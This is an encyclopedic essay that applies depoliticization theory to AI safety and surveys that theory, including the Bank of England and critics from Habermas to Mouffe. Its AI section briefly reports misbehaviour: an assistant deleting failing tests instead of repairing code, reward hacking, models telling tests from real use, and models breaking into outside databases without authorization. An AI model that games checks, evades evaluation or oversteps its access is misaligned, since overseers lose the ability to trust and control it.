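# Depoliticization theory applied to AI safety

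## AI safety and the charge that it takes politics out of AI

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. Alignment, its best-known branch, is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals or follow the instructions that people intend. Within a few years, both have grown from small specialisms into subjects that governments fund, legislate on and hold summits about.

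Critics say AI safety makes questions about how AI should develop, and for whose benefit, look like technical problems, so that experts and companies settle matters that voters and their representatives ought to argue over. Political scientists call this depoliticization, meaning that a choice people could contest moves out of open political dispute. The idea is older than the AI debate. The anthropologist James Ferguson, for instance, coined the phrase "anti-politics machine" in a study of a rural development project in Lesotho.

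### What the words mean

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) offer a simple definition: a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect that many safety researchers would agree, but show that people in the field often work with a narrower idea. In practice, "AI safety" tends to mean catastrophic risks from future systems, or a branch of safety engineering, so work on biased algorithms, privacy or misinformation looks marginal even though it plainly concerns harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the definition matters because it affects who counts as an expert, and so who takes part when politicians discuss safety.

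AI safety's narrowness comes partly from its origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about very capable general-purpose machines as a threat to human existence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned such worries into engineering tasks, including preventing reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the job, and scalable oversight, which means supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check.

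Alignment has several definitions, not all compatible. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a common one is keeping an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intend. Scientists know little about what goals or values present systems have, if they have coherent ones at all. Most current research therefore deals only with behaviour and uses a narrower working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". An assistant that is asked to repair a program but deletes the failing tests instead is misaligned in this sense.

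The difficulty is that "intended" is ambiguous. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists several things it can refer to: an explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence the user expected, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. It can also refer to different people's intentions, and a developer, a paying customer and a person affected by the system's decisions may all want different things. Yet *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes alignment research for rarely trying to define the values it aims at. This is one point on which the research is open to political objection.

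Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify keep changing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability and sets no fixed threshold of model size or computing power. Lawmakers need a firmer line. New York's RAISE Act identifies large developers by annual revenue of more than $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In July 2026 the White House was reportedly close to finishing a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release. Which models it would cover was one of the questions still open, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

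### Who is involved

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the frontier models and hold much of the technical expertise on them. Governments have set up institutes to do some of the testing themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also runs a £15 million alignment research programme. It cannot compel anyone, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stresses that the institute is not a regulator and that its work has depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

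Governments have also held international summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in 2026, which have produced declarations. The governments at Bletchley commissioned a recurring scientific assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which makes no policy recommendations.

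Many of the critics come from research on fairness, accountability and ethics in automated systems, or from policy organisations such as Data & Society. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Data & Society's policy director, Chen (2023), objected even to a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris counted threats to individuals and communities as AI risks, because it still anchored policy to "safe AI". The dispute is partly about which harms count as AI risks, but some critics also doubt that these harms should be grouped under "safety" at all.

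### "AI safety on whose terms?"

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the charge briefly in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023. Large language models had just come into wide use, and governments were turning to the safety field for answers. Britain had put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning its AI safety summit. In a summary circulated by the Social Science Research Council, Lazar and Nelson observe that the big companies were purportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They judged the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate to address critical questions" at a time when research priorities were taking shape.

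They called instead for a sociotechnical approach, claiming that nothing else could truly limit AI's current and potential dangers. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, explains that this approach considers an AI system's risks within the wider social systems to which it belongs. For example, if an agency uses a model to sort claims for disability benefit, a technical test can establish how often the model applies the agency's rules correctly. But the harm may depend less on the model than on whether an official can overrule it, whether a claimant can appeal, and whether the agency bought it in order to dismiss the officials. At a workshop for safety researchers and researchers on fairness and ethics, Lazar said that technical work has to take incentive structures and power relations into account (Stanford HAI, 2024).

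Lazar and Nelson's title asks who sets the terms. An article published in The Conversation the same year argues that technologists shouldn't decide which risks and values count, because the rules for AI should be set through public debate and democratic institutions. It also cautions against relying on consultation as a remedy, since a company can gather feedback from a wider range of people and still leave no room for the larger questions.

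This version of the charge can be made even if the technical work is good. If alignment research succeeded completely and every system did exactly what its developer intended, those intentions would still be a private company's, and people outside the company might have had no say in them.

All this dates from 2023, and much has changed since. Nelson is now a senior adviser to the international report, although Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, partly to complement the work of a United Nations panel. Dangers that were hypothetical are now documented. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) recounts how models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorization. Laws have begun to follow. California's frontier AI statute took effect in January 2026, and those in New York and Illinois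 take effect in 2027. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Australian government's plans, announced in November 2026, for binding rules and a regulator.

### Whether to release a model

A company that has trained a model unusually good at finding software flaws must decide whether to release it. Testers can count how many known flaws the model finds in a set of programs, compare how far a novice gets with and without it, and record how often its safeguards refuse a request to attack someone else's system. These measurements are difficult, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected. But these are questions of fact, and two testers who disagree can in principle run another experiment.

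Even if the testers agree on everything, people might still disagree about when and how to release the model. A large hospital with a competent computing department might want it immediately, because it expects to find the holes in its own systems before anyone else does. A small town council that takes months to update its software might prefer that the company wait. As the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, discovering a vulnerability protects a service only if someone can deploy the fix. The company wants revenue. Independent researchers want the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that they can run and study it without the company's permission, but if the weights were public, everyone else could do the same. City Journal's *Should We Pause AI* asks whether it is more dangerous to give everyone full access to the most powerful models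 or to confine them to a few select companies and institutions. No benchmark can determine how much of the council's exposure the hospital's gain is worth, so someone has to decide who carries the risk.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress raises both technical and political questions. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and only the Department of Commerce could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington for an order. Experts can estimate whether a given model is likely to cross those thresholds, but they can't determine by testing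 whether the bill is right to set the casualty threshold at 50 and leave out mass unemployment.

The Commons committee draws a similar division for Britain, saying that research should inform decisions about the risks society accepts, but that a government accountable to Parliament must make them. This division is less clear than it sounds, because anyone who designs a testing programme to look for cyberattacks but not lost jobs has already judged which harms matter.

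### Three complaints and their evidence

Critics often make three complaints without separating them: that safety research is too narrow, that it serves the companies, and that it removes choices from democratic dispute. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, make all three within a couple of paragraphs. They argue that talk of catastrophe can divert attention from documented harms. It can also support licensing and rules based on computing power, which may favour established laboratories over smaller rivals. And it turns decisions about infrastructure, energy and labour into "matters of engineering rather than collective democratic choice". All three complaints may be right, but evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

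The charge that AI safety research is too narrow can be checked by reading the research. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes the charge in its title, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) supports it by arguing that safety can be evaluated only in the context of use. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a broad field working on immediate problems in current systems. The most frequent concern was models that fail on noisy or unusual data.

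The review is good evidence against the idea that safety researchers think only about extinction, but weaker evidence than it looks against the charge that the field is narrow in Lazar and Nelson's sense. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and left out the online forums and most of the preprints where much of the field publishes. The search term "robust" was bound to bring in papers on noisy data. The largest cluster of terms in the abstracts concerned people, society, trust and accountability, but a great many of the papers add breadth only across technical topics.

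Even if the critics are right on this point, nothing yet follows about democracy. The public can fiercely debate a narrow field, and specialists in a very broad one could turn bias, pay and pollution into indicators that they manage without consulting anyone.

Whether safety work serves the companies depends on who bears the cost of compliance, whose rivals drop out, and who gets to write the rules. Luccioni and LaCroix sensibly say that the effect depends on how a measure is designed. New York's law places its duties only on developers above the $500 million line, so it doesn't seem designed to keep small competitors out. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, which a large developer might well welcome. But companies can gain from a measure that remains politically contested. When an industry lobbies for a tariff, legislators and newspapers fight over it, and the tariff is still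 a political issue. A measure can also be removed from politics without benefiting the companies, as when an unelected regulator applies a fixed rule that costs them heavily and that no voter can challenge.

A House of Lords committee showed in February 2024 that one can hold the other two complaints without the one about democracy. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee found the government too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulator. It made these criticisms of government policy in a published parliamentary report, which is a highly political setting.

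Depoliticization theory concerns only the removal of choices from democratic dispute. To show that this has happened, a critic has to identify a real choice with winners and losers, show that somebody recast it as non-political or moved it elsewhere, and show that open contest or accountability fell as a result. The last step is the hardest, because technical language is easy to quote but shows only how its writers framed the matter. The critic also has to establish who could object, vote or sue before the change, and who can now.

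Luccioni and LaCroix run into this problem. They argue that alarm about AI depoliticizes decisions on infrastructure and energy, yet their introduction calls opposition to data centres one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 US midterms, and lists New York State, San Francisco and Thailand among the places that have temporarily halted construction. Perhaps the technical framing failed for data centres, which people can see, and works better on decisions they can't see, such as how a company trains its models. Or perhaps it never had much effect. Distinguishing between these explanations would require evidence about particular decisions, including what happened to the public debate over each.

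## What depoliticization means and the forms it takes

In 1962 the Swedish sociologist Ulf Himmelstrand thought party politics was turning into "a dull, technical discussion about means for promoting goals questioned by none". He called this depoliticization, as Alen Toplišek recounts in *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*. Himmelstrand was describing a whole society that had stopped arguing about ends. Most political scientists now use the word more narrowly, for something that specific people do to specific decisions. They usually start from Peter Burnham, who studied how Tony Blair's Labour government ran the British economy and in 2001 defined depoliticization as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making".

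Ministers who hand a decision to a board of experts distance themselves from it, but the decision is as political as before because it still helps some people and hurts others. Burnham (2015), in *Depoliticisation*, rejects the simpler ideas that depoliticization means an absence of politics or just the use of quangos (public bodies that work at a distance from ministers). He thinks governments may paradoxically gain control by distancing themselves from decisions. For example, a finance minister who wants high interest rates may find them easier to keep up if voters blame somebody else.

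In 2006, Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller gave a longer definition of depoliticization as the tools, mechanisms and institutions politicians use to try to govern indirectly, or to try to persuade the public that it is no longer reasonable to hold them responsible for an issue. Either is enough, so a politician can depoliticize an issue by quietly giving up a power, or by keeping every power and merely denying having a choice. Flinders and Buller also thought "arena-shifting" would be a more accurate name. Wamsley (2025) explains in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* that the politics continues, but in places further from elections and public argument.

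### The Bank of England in 1997

The standard example is central bank independence. Until 1997 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, set interest rates. When rates rise, many people pay more on their mortgages and some may lose their jobs, while savers earn more and prices rise more slowly. Days after Labour won the May 1997 election, the new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set rates instead.

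Gordon Brown, as Chancellor, kept the power to set the Bank of England's inflation target. In June 1997 he set it at 2.5% for retail price inflation, excluding mortgage interest payments, which go up when the Bank raises rates and would have made its efforts to curb inflation appear to add to it. The Chancellor confirms the target in each Budget and can change it, as Brown did in 2003. By law, the Bank must maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment.

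Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates by limiting the Treasury's power over it. The Treasury had held a general power to give the Bank directions since 1946, and section 10 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* added "except in relation to monetary policy". A Monetary Policy Committee of nine now votes on the rate. According to the Bank, when the Act passed the committee was to consist of the Governor, two Deputy Governors, two members appointed by the Bank after consulting the Chancellor, and four appointed by the Chancellor. A Treasury representative may attend and speak but not vote.

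Ministers therefore kept the target, four of the nine seats, and influence over the choice of Governor. They can also take the decision back. Section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* lets the Treasury direct the Bank on monetary policy, after consulting the Governor, if the Treasury itself is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* overstates the change when it describes independence as "removing political control over monetary policy", because ministers gave up control over each month's rate but still decided what the rate was meant to achieve.

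Who gets the blame is less settled. The arrangement makes the Bank answerable, since its Governor must write the Chancellor an open letter whenever inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. The Bank was indeed blamed after inflation passed 11% in 2022. The University of Essex's *Reassessing the independence of the Bank of England* (2023) mentions heated discussion of the Bank's performance and the lowest levels of public confidence in it. But the Bank can point to the government's role. In a letter to the Lords committee, Governor Andrew Bailey (2024) wrote that the Monetary Policy Committee acts in line with its statutory objectives and the remit that the government gives it.

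The Bank of England may not have gained power in 1997. Burnham argues in *The Alternative Externalisation Strategy, operational independence and the Bank of England* (2016) that the government devised operational independence to reduce the Bank's remit. He says the Bank widened its role only after the financial crisis began in 2007, when it became more visible and commented more broadly on government policy. If he is right, a body that ministers use to keep a decision out of politics can itself become a political actor.

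### Principles, tactics and tools

Flinders and Buller divide depoliticization into three levels. The principle, at the top, is a general belief that ministers should govern some area indirectly. Tactics are the broad ways of acting on that belief, and tools are the particular instruments, such as the Monetary Policy Committee and the 2.5% inflation target. The distinction matters because governments set up committees and adopt numerical targets for many reasons, so finding a tool does not by itself show that anybody held the principle.

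They distinguish three tactics. In the institutional tactic, politicians set the broad terms and an appointed body, such as the Monetary Policy Committee, makes the individual decisions.

The rule-based tactic ties decisions to an explicit rule or number, so that discretion seems unnecessary. Examples include the inflation target and Britain's membership of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism from 1990 to 1992, which committed the government to keeping the pound within a set band against other currencies. British governments had earlier tried money-supply targets, without much success. Such rules bind governments less than they seem to. Wamsley points out that British governments frequently break or adjust the fiscal rules they impose on themselves. On this reading, a government gets much of the benefit by appealing to discipline, whether or not it keeps to the rule.

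Preference-shaping means persuading people that an issue is, or should be, beyond political control. Wamsley describes how the centrist "Third Way" governments of the 1990s presented globalization as an unavoidable constraint, arguing that financial markets were so integrated that economic policy had to match investors' expectations. Such a claim can work without anyone losing a legal power, because a government that believes it, or finds it convenient, stops proposing alternatives.

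Real cases combine these tactics. Brown delegated the interest rate decision and fixed the goal with a number, and the argument that elected politicians couldn't be trusted with interest rates helped persuade people. Even with a rule, much may be left to discretion. A 2.5% inflation target doesn't determine the right interest rate, so the committee's nine members still have to use their judgment when they vote. They often disagree, because they have to judge what inflation will do over the next couple of years and how much unemployment is tolerable in the meantime.

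### Where an issue can go

In *Why We Hate Politics* (2007), Colin Hay, another British political scientist, defines politics as "the realm of contingency and deliberation", so an issue is political when people could act otherwise and can argue about it. He distinguishes four places where an issue can be: in government; in the public sphere outside government, where newspapers and campaigners argue about it; in the private sphere, where households and individuals decide for themselves; or in what he calls the realm of necessity, where people treat it as fate and nobody decides anything.

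Politicization moves an issue up this ladder towards government, and depoliticization moves it down. Toplišek collects some of Hay's examples. People who questioned the authority of the Church politicized matters that had seemed beyond human choice. A government that considers whether parents may smack their children politicizes something that many families regard as their own business. Examples of depoliticization include the British government selling off state assets in the 1980s and politicians treating environmental damage as something for consumers to fix by choosing what to buy.

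The ladder has an advantage over a list of ministers' tactics because it also describes how issues become political again. Toplišek argues that its weakness is in explaining why depoliticization happens. Hay looks for the causes in how voters, journalists and politicians see the world, and Toplišek thinks this leaves out the ideologies and power relations that produce those perceptions. He also doubts that the process is linear, and prefers to think of depoliticization and repoliticization as a cycle.

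Wood and Flinders (2014), in *Rethinking depoliticisation*, built on Hay's ladder. They criticized earlier research for concentrating on governments and neglecting repoliticization, and proposed three "faces" of depoliticization. In a summary for the journal's blog, Wood matches each face to a move between Hay's spheres. In governmental depoliticization, ministers delegate decisions to technocrats or quangos. In societal depoliticization, an issue fades from public debate because journalists, interest groups, celebrities and others discuss it less. In discursive depoliticization, people talk about an issue as though nobody could do anything about it, or there were only one thing to do.

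The schemes overlap a great deal, but they don't line up.

| What happens to the issue | Flinders and Buller | Hay | Wood and Flinders | Where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers hand it to an arm's-length body | Institutional tactic | Moves from government to the public sphere | Governmental face | The body is usually still part of the state |
| Ministers tie it to a rule or number | Rule-based tactic | No move of its own | No face of its own | Only Flinders and Buller treat rules separately |
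| People stop discussing it, or treat it as a personal matter | Preference-shaping, if politicians bring this about | Moves from the public to the private sphere | Societal face | Flinders and Buller look for a politician behind the change |
| People speak of it as fate | Preference-shaping | Moves into the realm of necessity | Discursive face | Preference-shaping also includes the claim that an issue *should* be beyond politics |

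Flinders and Buller's preference-shaping, in the bottom row, differs from Hay's realm of necessity. Saying that politicians should not set interest rates is preference-shaping, but it doesn't put interest rates in the realm of necessity, because everyone involved knows that politicians could set them.

Wood and Flinders' scheme also fits Wood's own example awkwardly. He defines the discursive face as a shift from the private sphere into necessity, but his example is immigration. Immigration can be a loud public topic and still count as depoliticized if people discuss only one policy, limiting immigration as far as possible. An issue like that never passes through the private sphere. It seems better to treat Hay's four places as locations where an issue can be, without assuming that issues move between them one step at a time.

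### How far the word can stretch

Burnham objects to this widening because he thinks the more expansive uses "often lack a cutting edge" and end in the bland assertion that depoliticization is everywhere. He would rather keep the word for a governing strategy, tied to what ministers and senior officials do to avoid or manage crises. Within those limits he sees room to develop the term, which can describe simple off-loading to an agency, a whole style of government, or the ways a state imposes austerity while making the pressure seem to come from outside.

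Hay (2014), in *Depoliticisation as process, governance as practice*, agrees that scholars should study how politicization and depoliticization interact, but says that the earlier work already gave them the means to do it. Because the newer studies extend that work, he calls them a "second generation" rather than a "second wave". Hay had been named as part of the first wave, and he admits at the start of his reply that people in that position make stubborn adversaries.

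*Post-politics of (Scottish) planning* (Kanninen, 2018) reports that Hay referred to Steven Lukes's account of power instead of the three faces. Lukes held that people exercise power when they win an open decision, when they keep a conflict off the agenda, and when they shape what others want so that no conflict appears. If power can work in this third way, a lack of conflict doesn't prove that people agree.

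Burnham's worry seems the more serious one for anyone who wants to use the concept. In a case like Wood's immigration example, people may discuss only one option because nobody can get a hearing for the others, or because they have heard the others and rejected them. If both count as depoliticization, then every argument that somebody wins ends in depoliticization, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. But Lukes's point means that one can't assume the agreement is genuine either. Telling the cases apart is difficult, though surely not impossible. One would need to look for people who hold another view and have nowhere to argue for it, or test whether public opinion shifts when someone presents the missing options.

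Wamsley thinks the main authors disagree about what states are, not just about labels. Burnham draws on Open Marxism, which holds that capitalist states obscure the conflict between workers and owners by keeping politics and economics apart. Hay, a constructivist institutionalist, thinks ideas and interpretations shape what politicians believe they can do, especially in a crisis.

Wamsley finds two conflicting theories in Burnham. In one, particular politicians depoliticize a decision to escape blame for it, and could have chosen otherwise. In the other, depoliticization is a necessary function of any capitalist state. But if every capitalist state does it all the time, the second theory can't be used to identify what was special about 1997, and it leaves little to distinguish the managed economies of the post-war decades from what replaced them. Hay had already called Burnham's approach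 fatalistic about crises. Burnham replies in *Neo-liberalism, crisis and the contradictions of depoliticisation* that depoliticized strategies failed to protect governments from crisis and helped cause a crisis of the state itself. This answers the charge that Burnham treats depoliticization as always successful, but it doesn't really answer Wamsley's question of how to tell a specific strategy from what capitalist states do all the time.

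Constructivists have the opposite problem. They can follow a particular decision closely and are good at showing that a supposed necessity was a choice, but according to Wamsley they often can't explain why one idea prevailed over another, because they pay too little attention to who had the power to promote it. He adds that neither approach explains the populist backlash against government by experts very well. He instead draws on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci and treats that backlash as a symptom of a wider crisis of representation in capitalist democracies.

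### Three conditions

One can recognize a case of depoliticization without settling any of this. Both camps could apply the three conditions already put to critics of AI safety before they start to disagree about causes: there is a real choice with winners and losers, that choice is recast or relocated, and open contest or accountability falls as a result. This test is a synthesis made for this text, and none of the writers discussed above proposes it. Each condition is meant to exclude certain cases.

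The first comes from Hay's idea that politics requires contingency. If a physical law rules out an option, someone who says so is informing the public, not depoliticizing the issue. The mention of winners and losers excludes routine administration, such as choosing a ministry's payroll software.

The second condition combines Burnham's "one remove" with the two halves of Flinders and Buller's definition, so it covers both a minister who hands a decision to someone else and one who keeps it but calls it inevitable. The condition does not depend on motive, so both a sincere expert and a politician dodging blame can meet it.

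The third condition addresses Burnham's worry that depoliticization will be found everywhere. It is stricter than Flinders and Buller's account, which covers what politicians attempt and so includes attempts that fail. Here, failed attempts don't count. A loss of either contest or accountability is enough to meet the condition. Contest means that people argue in public for different options. Accountability means that somebody has to answer for the decision to people who can do something about it. The two often rise and fall together, but one can fall without the other.

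The Bank of England meets all three conditions. Interest rates have winners and losers, and Parliament moved the decision to a committee. Before 1997, voters who disliked the rate could vote out the government whose Chancellor had set it. Since then they have had no vote on the people who set it, and the Chancellor can truthfully say the decision was someone else's. Accountability to voters fell, even though the committee has to explain itself to Parliament. The loss of public contest was at least partly reversible, since in 2023 people were arguing loudly about the Bank and a House of Lords committee was examining its independence. None of this settles whether the reform was a good idea, because voters may be right to hand over some decisions.

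Fertility treatment is harder to classify. Wood mentions IVF as an issue that governments handle at arm's length but people still debate. In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has licensed clinics since 1991. Which treatments and embryo research to allow is a real choice, and Parliament gave the individual decisions to an appointed body. Open contest doesn't seem to have fallen, because people argue as much as ever about embryos, donors and who may have treatment. Whether this case counts as depoliticization therefore depends on accountability, and the answer to that depends on what one compares the authority with.

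Before 1991, British doctors and clinics made these decisions under a voluntary scheme set up by their own professional bodies. The authority gave the public more influence over the decisions, so compared with what came earlier, this was politicization, and the issue moved up Hay's ladder. The authority does provide less accountability than a health minister who signed every licence and answered for it in the House of Commons, but Britain never had such a minister. Anyone who still prefers that comparison would have to show that Britain would probably have got one if Parliament hadn't created the authority.

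The same difficulty arises in AI, where a private company has often been making the decision all along. A critic who says a safety institute has taken a choice away from voters needs to show that voters or their representatives had that choice, or were about to get it.

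## Expert rule, post-politics and the case for removing decisions from politics

Critics often run depoliticization together with technocracy, regulatory capture and post-politics, but each can occur without the others.

In a technocracy, people who claim authority on the basis of their expertise hold all or much of the power. Italy had a fairly pure case from November 2011, when the economist Mario Monti, who had never stood for election, formed a government without party politicians. Yet the political dispute over its pension cuts continued. Unions went on strike, parliament had to pass the measures, and the parties allied with Monti won about a tenth of the vote in February 2013.

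Depoliticization doesn't require experts. The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) describes James Fishkin's deliberative opinion poll, in which perhaps 300 randomly chosen people learn about a question, discuss it and then give their opinions. A government that bound itself to follow such a panel on where to build an airport would take the decision away from elected politicians and give it to people with no special knowledge.

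Independence from politicians can make it harder for an industry to capture its regulator. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, reports that the first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority resigned, allegedly because a minister pressed for lenient pollution limits on a textile firm near the minister's constituency. If the allegation is true, the firm benefited because the regulator was too close to politics. In Germany, the independent Cartel Office, a depoliticized body, opposed the merger of Daimler-Benz with the aerospace company MBB, but the Minister of Economics, an elected politician, overruled it and gave the companies what they wanted.

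Post-politics is the thesis that, across a whole society, expert management and managed consensus have replaced disagreement over ends. A country whose parties leave the electoral map to a commission but fight bitterly about everything else has depoliticized one issue and is far from post-political. The thesis would fit a country where all the main parties offer the same economic policy, even if ministers there had never delegated any of their powers.

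### Ends treated as means

The best-known critique of technocracy comes from the German social theorist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026). *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies* (Habermas, 1968) separates technical questions from practical ones. Technical questions are about the best means to a goal people have already accepted, while practical questions are about the norms a society should live by, and so about whether to have that goal at all. For example, how to bring inflation down to 2% is a technical question, but how many people should lose their jobs for the sake of stable prices is a practical one.

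He argues that defenders of nineteenth-century capitalism could present the market as a series of fair exchanges between free individuals, so no political authority had to answer for who got what. This defence stopped working once states intervened to keep the economy stable. Governments then justified themselves by promising growth, job security and welfare, and politics became largely a matter of preventing breakdowns. Preventing breakdowns looks like a technical task, and technical tasks don't depend on public discussion. Discussion might even get in the way, because people could ask why the economy is organized in a way that makes these tasks necessary. This kind of politics therefore "requires a depoliticization of the mass of the population".

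The public still has to accept such an arrangement, and Habermas took from Herbert Marcuse the idea that science and technology justify it. If growth depends on technical progress, and technical progress seems to follow its own logic, governments can only adapt, and voters can only choose between rival teams of administrators. Habermas thought this argument was false, because social interests still determined the direction and pace of technical progress. But he thought it was harder to attack than older ideologies, which had offered a picture of a just society that critics could compare with the real one.

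The lecture offers little evidence of how far the public had really withdrawn from politics, and Habermas gave it in 1968, a year of widespread protest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* notes that he was analysing the student protest movement in the same period, and he called the depoliticized public sphere the system's point of vulnerability. The distinction between technical and practical questions has held up better than the claim that the public had withdrawn.

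The distinction between choosing goals and choosing means may itself be too sharp. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, describes the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's objection that Habermas treats technical reasoning as neutral, when social values also shape the choice of means. For example, a city can reduce traffic by charging drivers or by closing streets. Both measures might meet the same target, but the charge is hardest on poor drivers and the closures are hardest on shops that need deliveries. Oraldi defends part of Habermas's position by separating technology from the narrow means-to-an-end reasoning with which Habermas equated it. This defence does not support the claim that everything becomes technical once voters have chosen the goal.

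### What the post-political critics mean by "the political"

Habermas wanted more public discussion of ends. The post-political critics, most of whom wrote after the Cold War, doubt that this is enough, and their reasons depend on what each means by politics.

The French philosopher Jacques Rancière contrasts politics with "the police", his term for the whole arrangement that gives people their places and determines whose speech counts as argument and whose as noise. Most of what parliaments and ministries do belongs to the police in this sense. Politics happens when people whom the arrangement leaves out act as equals anyway. One of his examples, in *Disagreement* (1995), is Jeanne Deroin, who ran in the French legislative election of 1849 although women could neither vote nor stand. Her candidacy exposed the fact that suffrage described as universal excluded half the population.

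The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe defines the political as antagonism, the ever-present possibility that people will divide into "us" and "them", and politics as the practices and institutions that try to create order despite this. In her view, no procedure can abolish conflict, so every settlement excludes somebody. She argues in *On the Political* (2005) that a healthy democracy turns enemies into adversaries, who try to defeat each other but accept each other's right to fight. She thinks the centrist leaders who claimed to have moved beyond left and right deprived people of a legitimate way to oppose them. Some of those people turned to the populist right, and the mainstream parties condemned them as immoral instead of arguing with them.

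Mouffe can therefore find the political in a parliament where the parties offer real alternatives, whereas Rancière finds it only when somebody disrupts the existing order. The geographer Erik Swyngedouw is closer to Rancière. He reserves "the political" for disputes that question the social order, and he applies the term to city government and climate policy. In his view, officials, companies and campaigners argue at length about carbon prices, technologies and what people should buy, but not about the economic system that produces the emissions.

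Broad consultation doesn't reassure these critics. Suppose a city wants a bigger airport and invites residents, airlines, unions and environmental groups to discuss three possible sites for a runway. It holds forty meetings, publishes every comment and moves the runway in response, but nobody at any meeting can choose to have no runway. Rancière would object that the city, by choosing whom to invite, has already decided who counts as affected. Mouffe would object that the final report hides the fact that some people lost by announcing a consensus. Swyngedouw would say that nobody discussed whether the region should depend on ever more flights. Afterwards the city can tell protesters that they had their chance. Opponents of the runway may be worse off than if the city had simply imposed it, because then everyone could at least have seen that somebody had made a decision.

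The full thesis is hard to test. If the forty meetings end in agreement, the critic can call it managed consensus, and if they end in a riot, the critic can call it the return of what the consensus suppressed. In *Depoliticisation, post-politics and the problem of change*, Buller, Dönmez and colleagues (2018) complain that accounts of depoliticization as a condition of a whole society seem to leave very little room for resistance. They find the rival account, which treats it as a governing strategy, too narrow because it neglects the people outside government who are most likely to resist. The point about consultation does not depend on the larger thesis and can be tested by checking whether participants were able to reject the question and whether a rejection would have changed anything.

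### Promises that elected governments cannot keep

None of this shows that elected politicians should make every decision. Majone defends what he calls non-majoritarian institutions, which perform public functions but don't answer directly to voters or their representatives. He doubts that the need for expertise fully explains why governments create them, because ministries can hire experts and politicians write very detailed tax laws. He grants that shifting blame is part of the explanation, but he thinks the main reason is that governments need people to believe their promises.

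His first premise is that a democratic government holds power only for a time, so it has little incentive to pursue policies that pay off after the next election. He adds that no parliament can bind the next one, so any promise may be broken. But many modern policies work only if millions of people expect them to last, and a government can't force investors or foreign governments to believe its promises. A body with a narrow task and no election to win has less reason to break them. He concludes that a government that delegates power to such a body can make commitments that nobody would believe if it kept the power itself.

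Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce in advance stops being the best policy once people have acted on the announcement. Majone mentions public utilities, whose assets have little other use. Suppose a company could build a waterworks for £60 million that would supply 10 million units of water over its life, at a running cost of £4 per unit. Customers value each unit at £15. Each unit costs £10 including construction, and the government promises to let the company charge £11.

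Once the plant is built, the company can't recover the £60 million, and it will keep running the plant at any price above £4. An election is coming, and the government could cut the price to £5.

| What happens | Customers gain | Company gains |
|---|---|---|
| The company builds and the government keeps its promise | £40 million | £10 million |
| The company builds and the government cuts the price to £5 | £100 million | −£50 million |
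| The company does not build | £0 | £0 |

Once the plant is built, the price cut benefits customers, who have far more votes than the company. The company can foresee this, so it doesn't build, and everyone is worse off than if the government had kept its word. The government may sincerely intend to charge £11 and still be unable to convince anyone. A regulator can make the promise of £11 believable if it has a legal duty to let efficient companies recover their costs and ministers can't dismiss its members for doing so.

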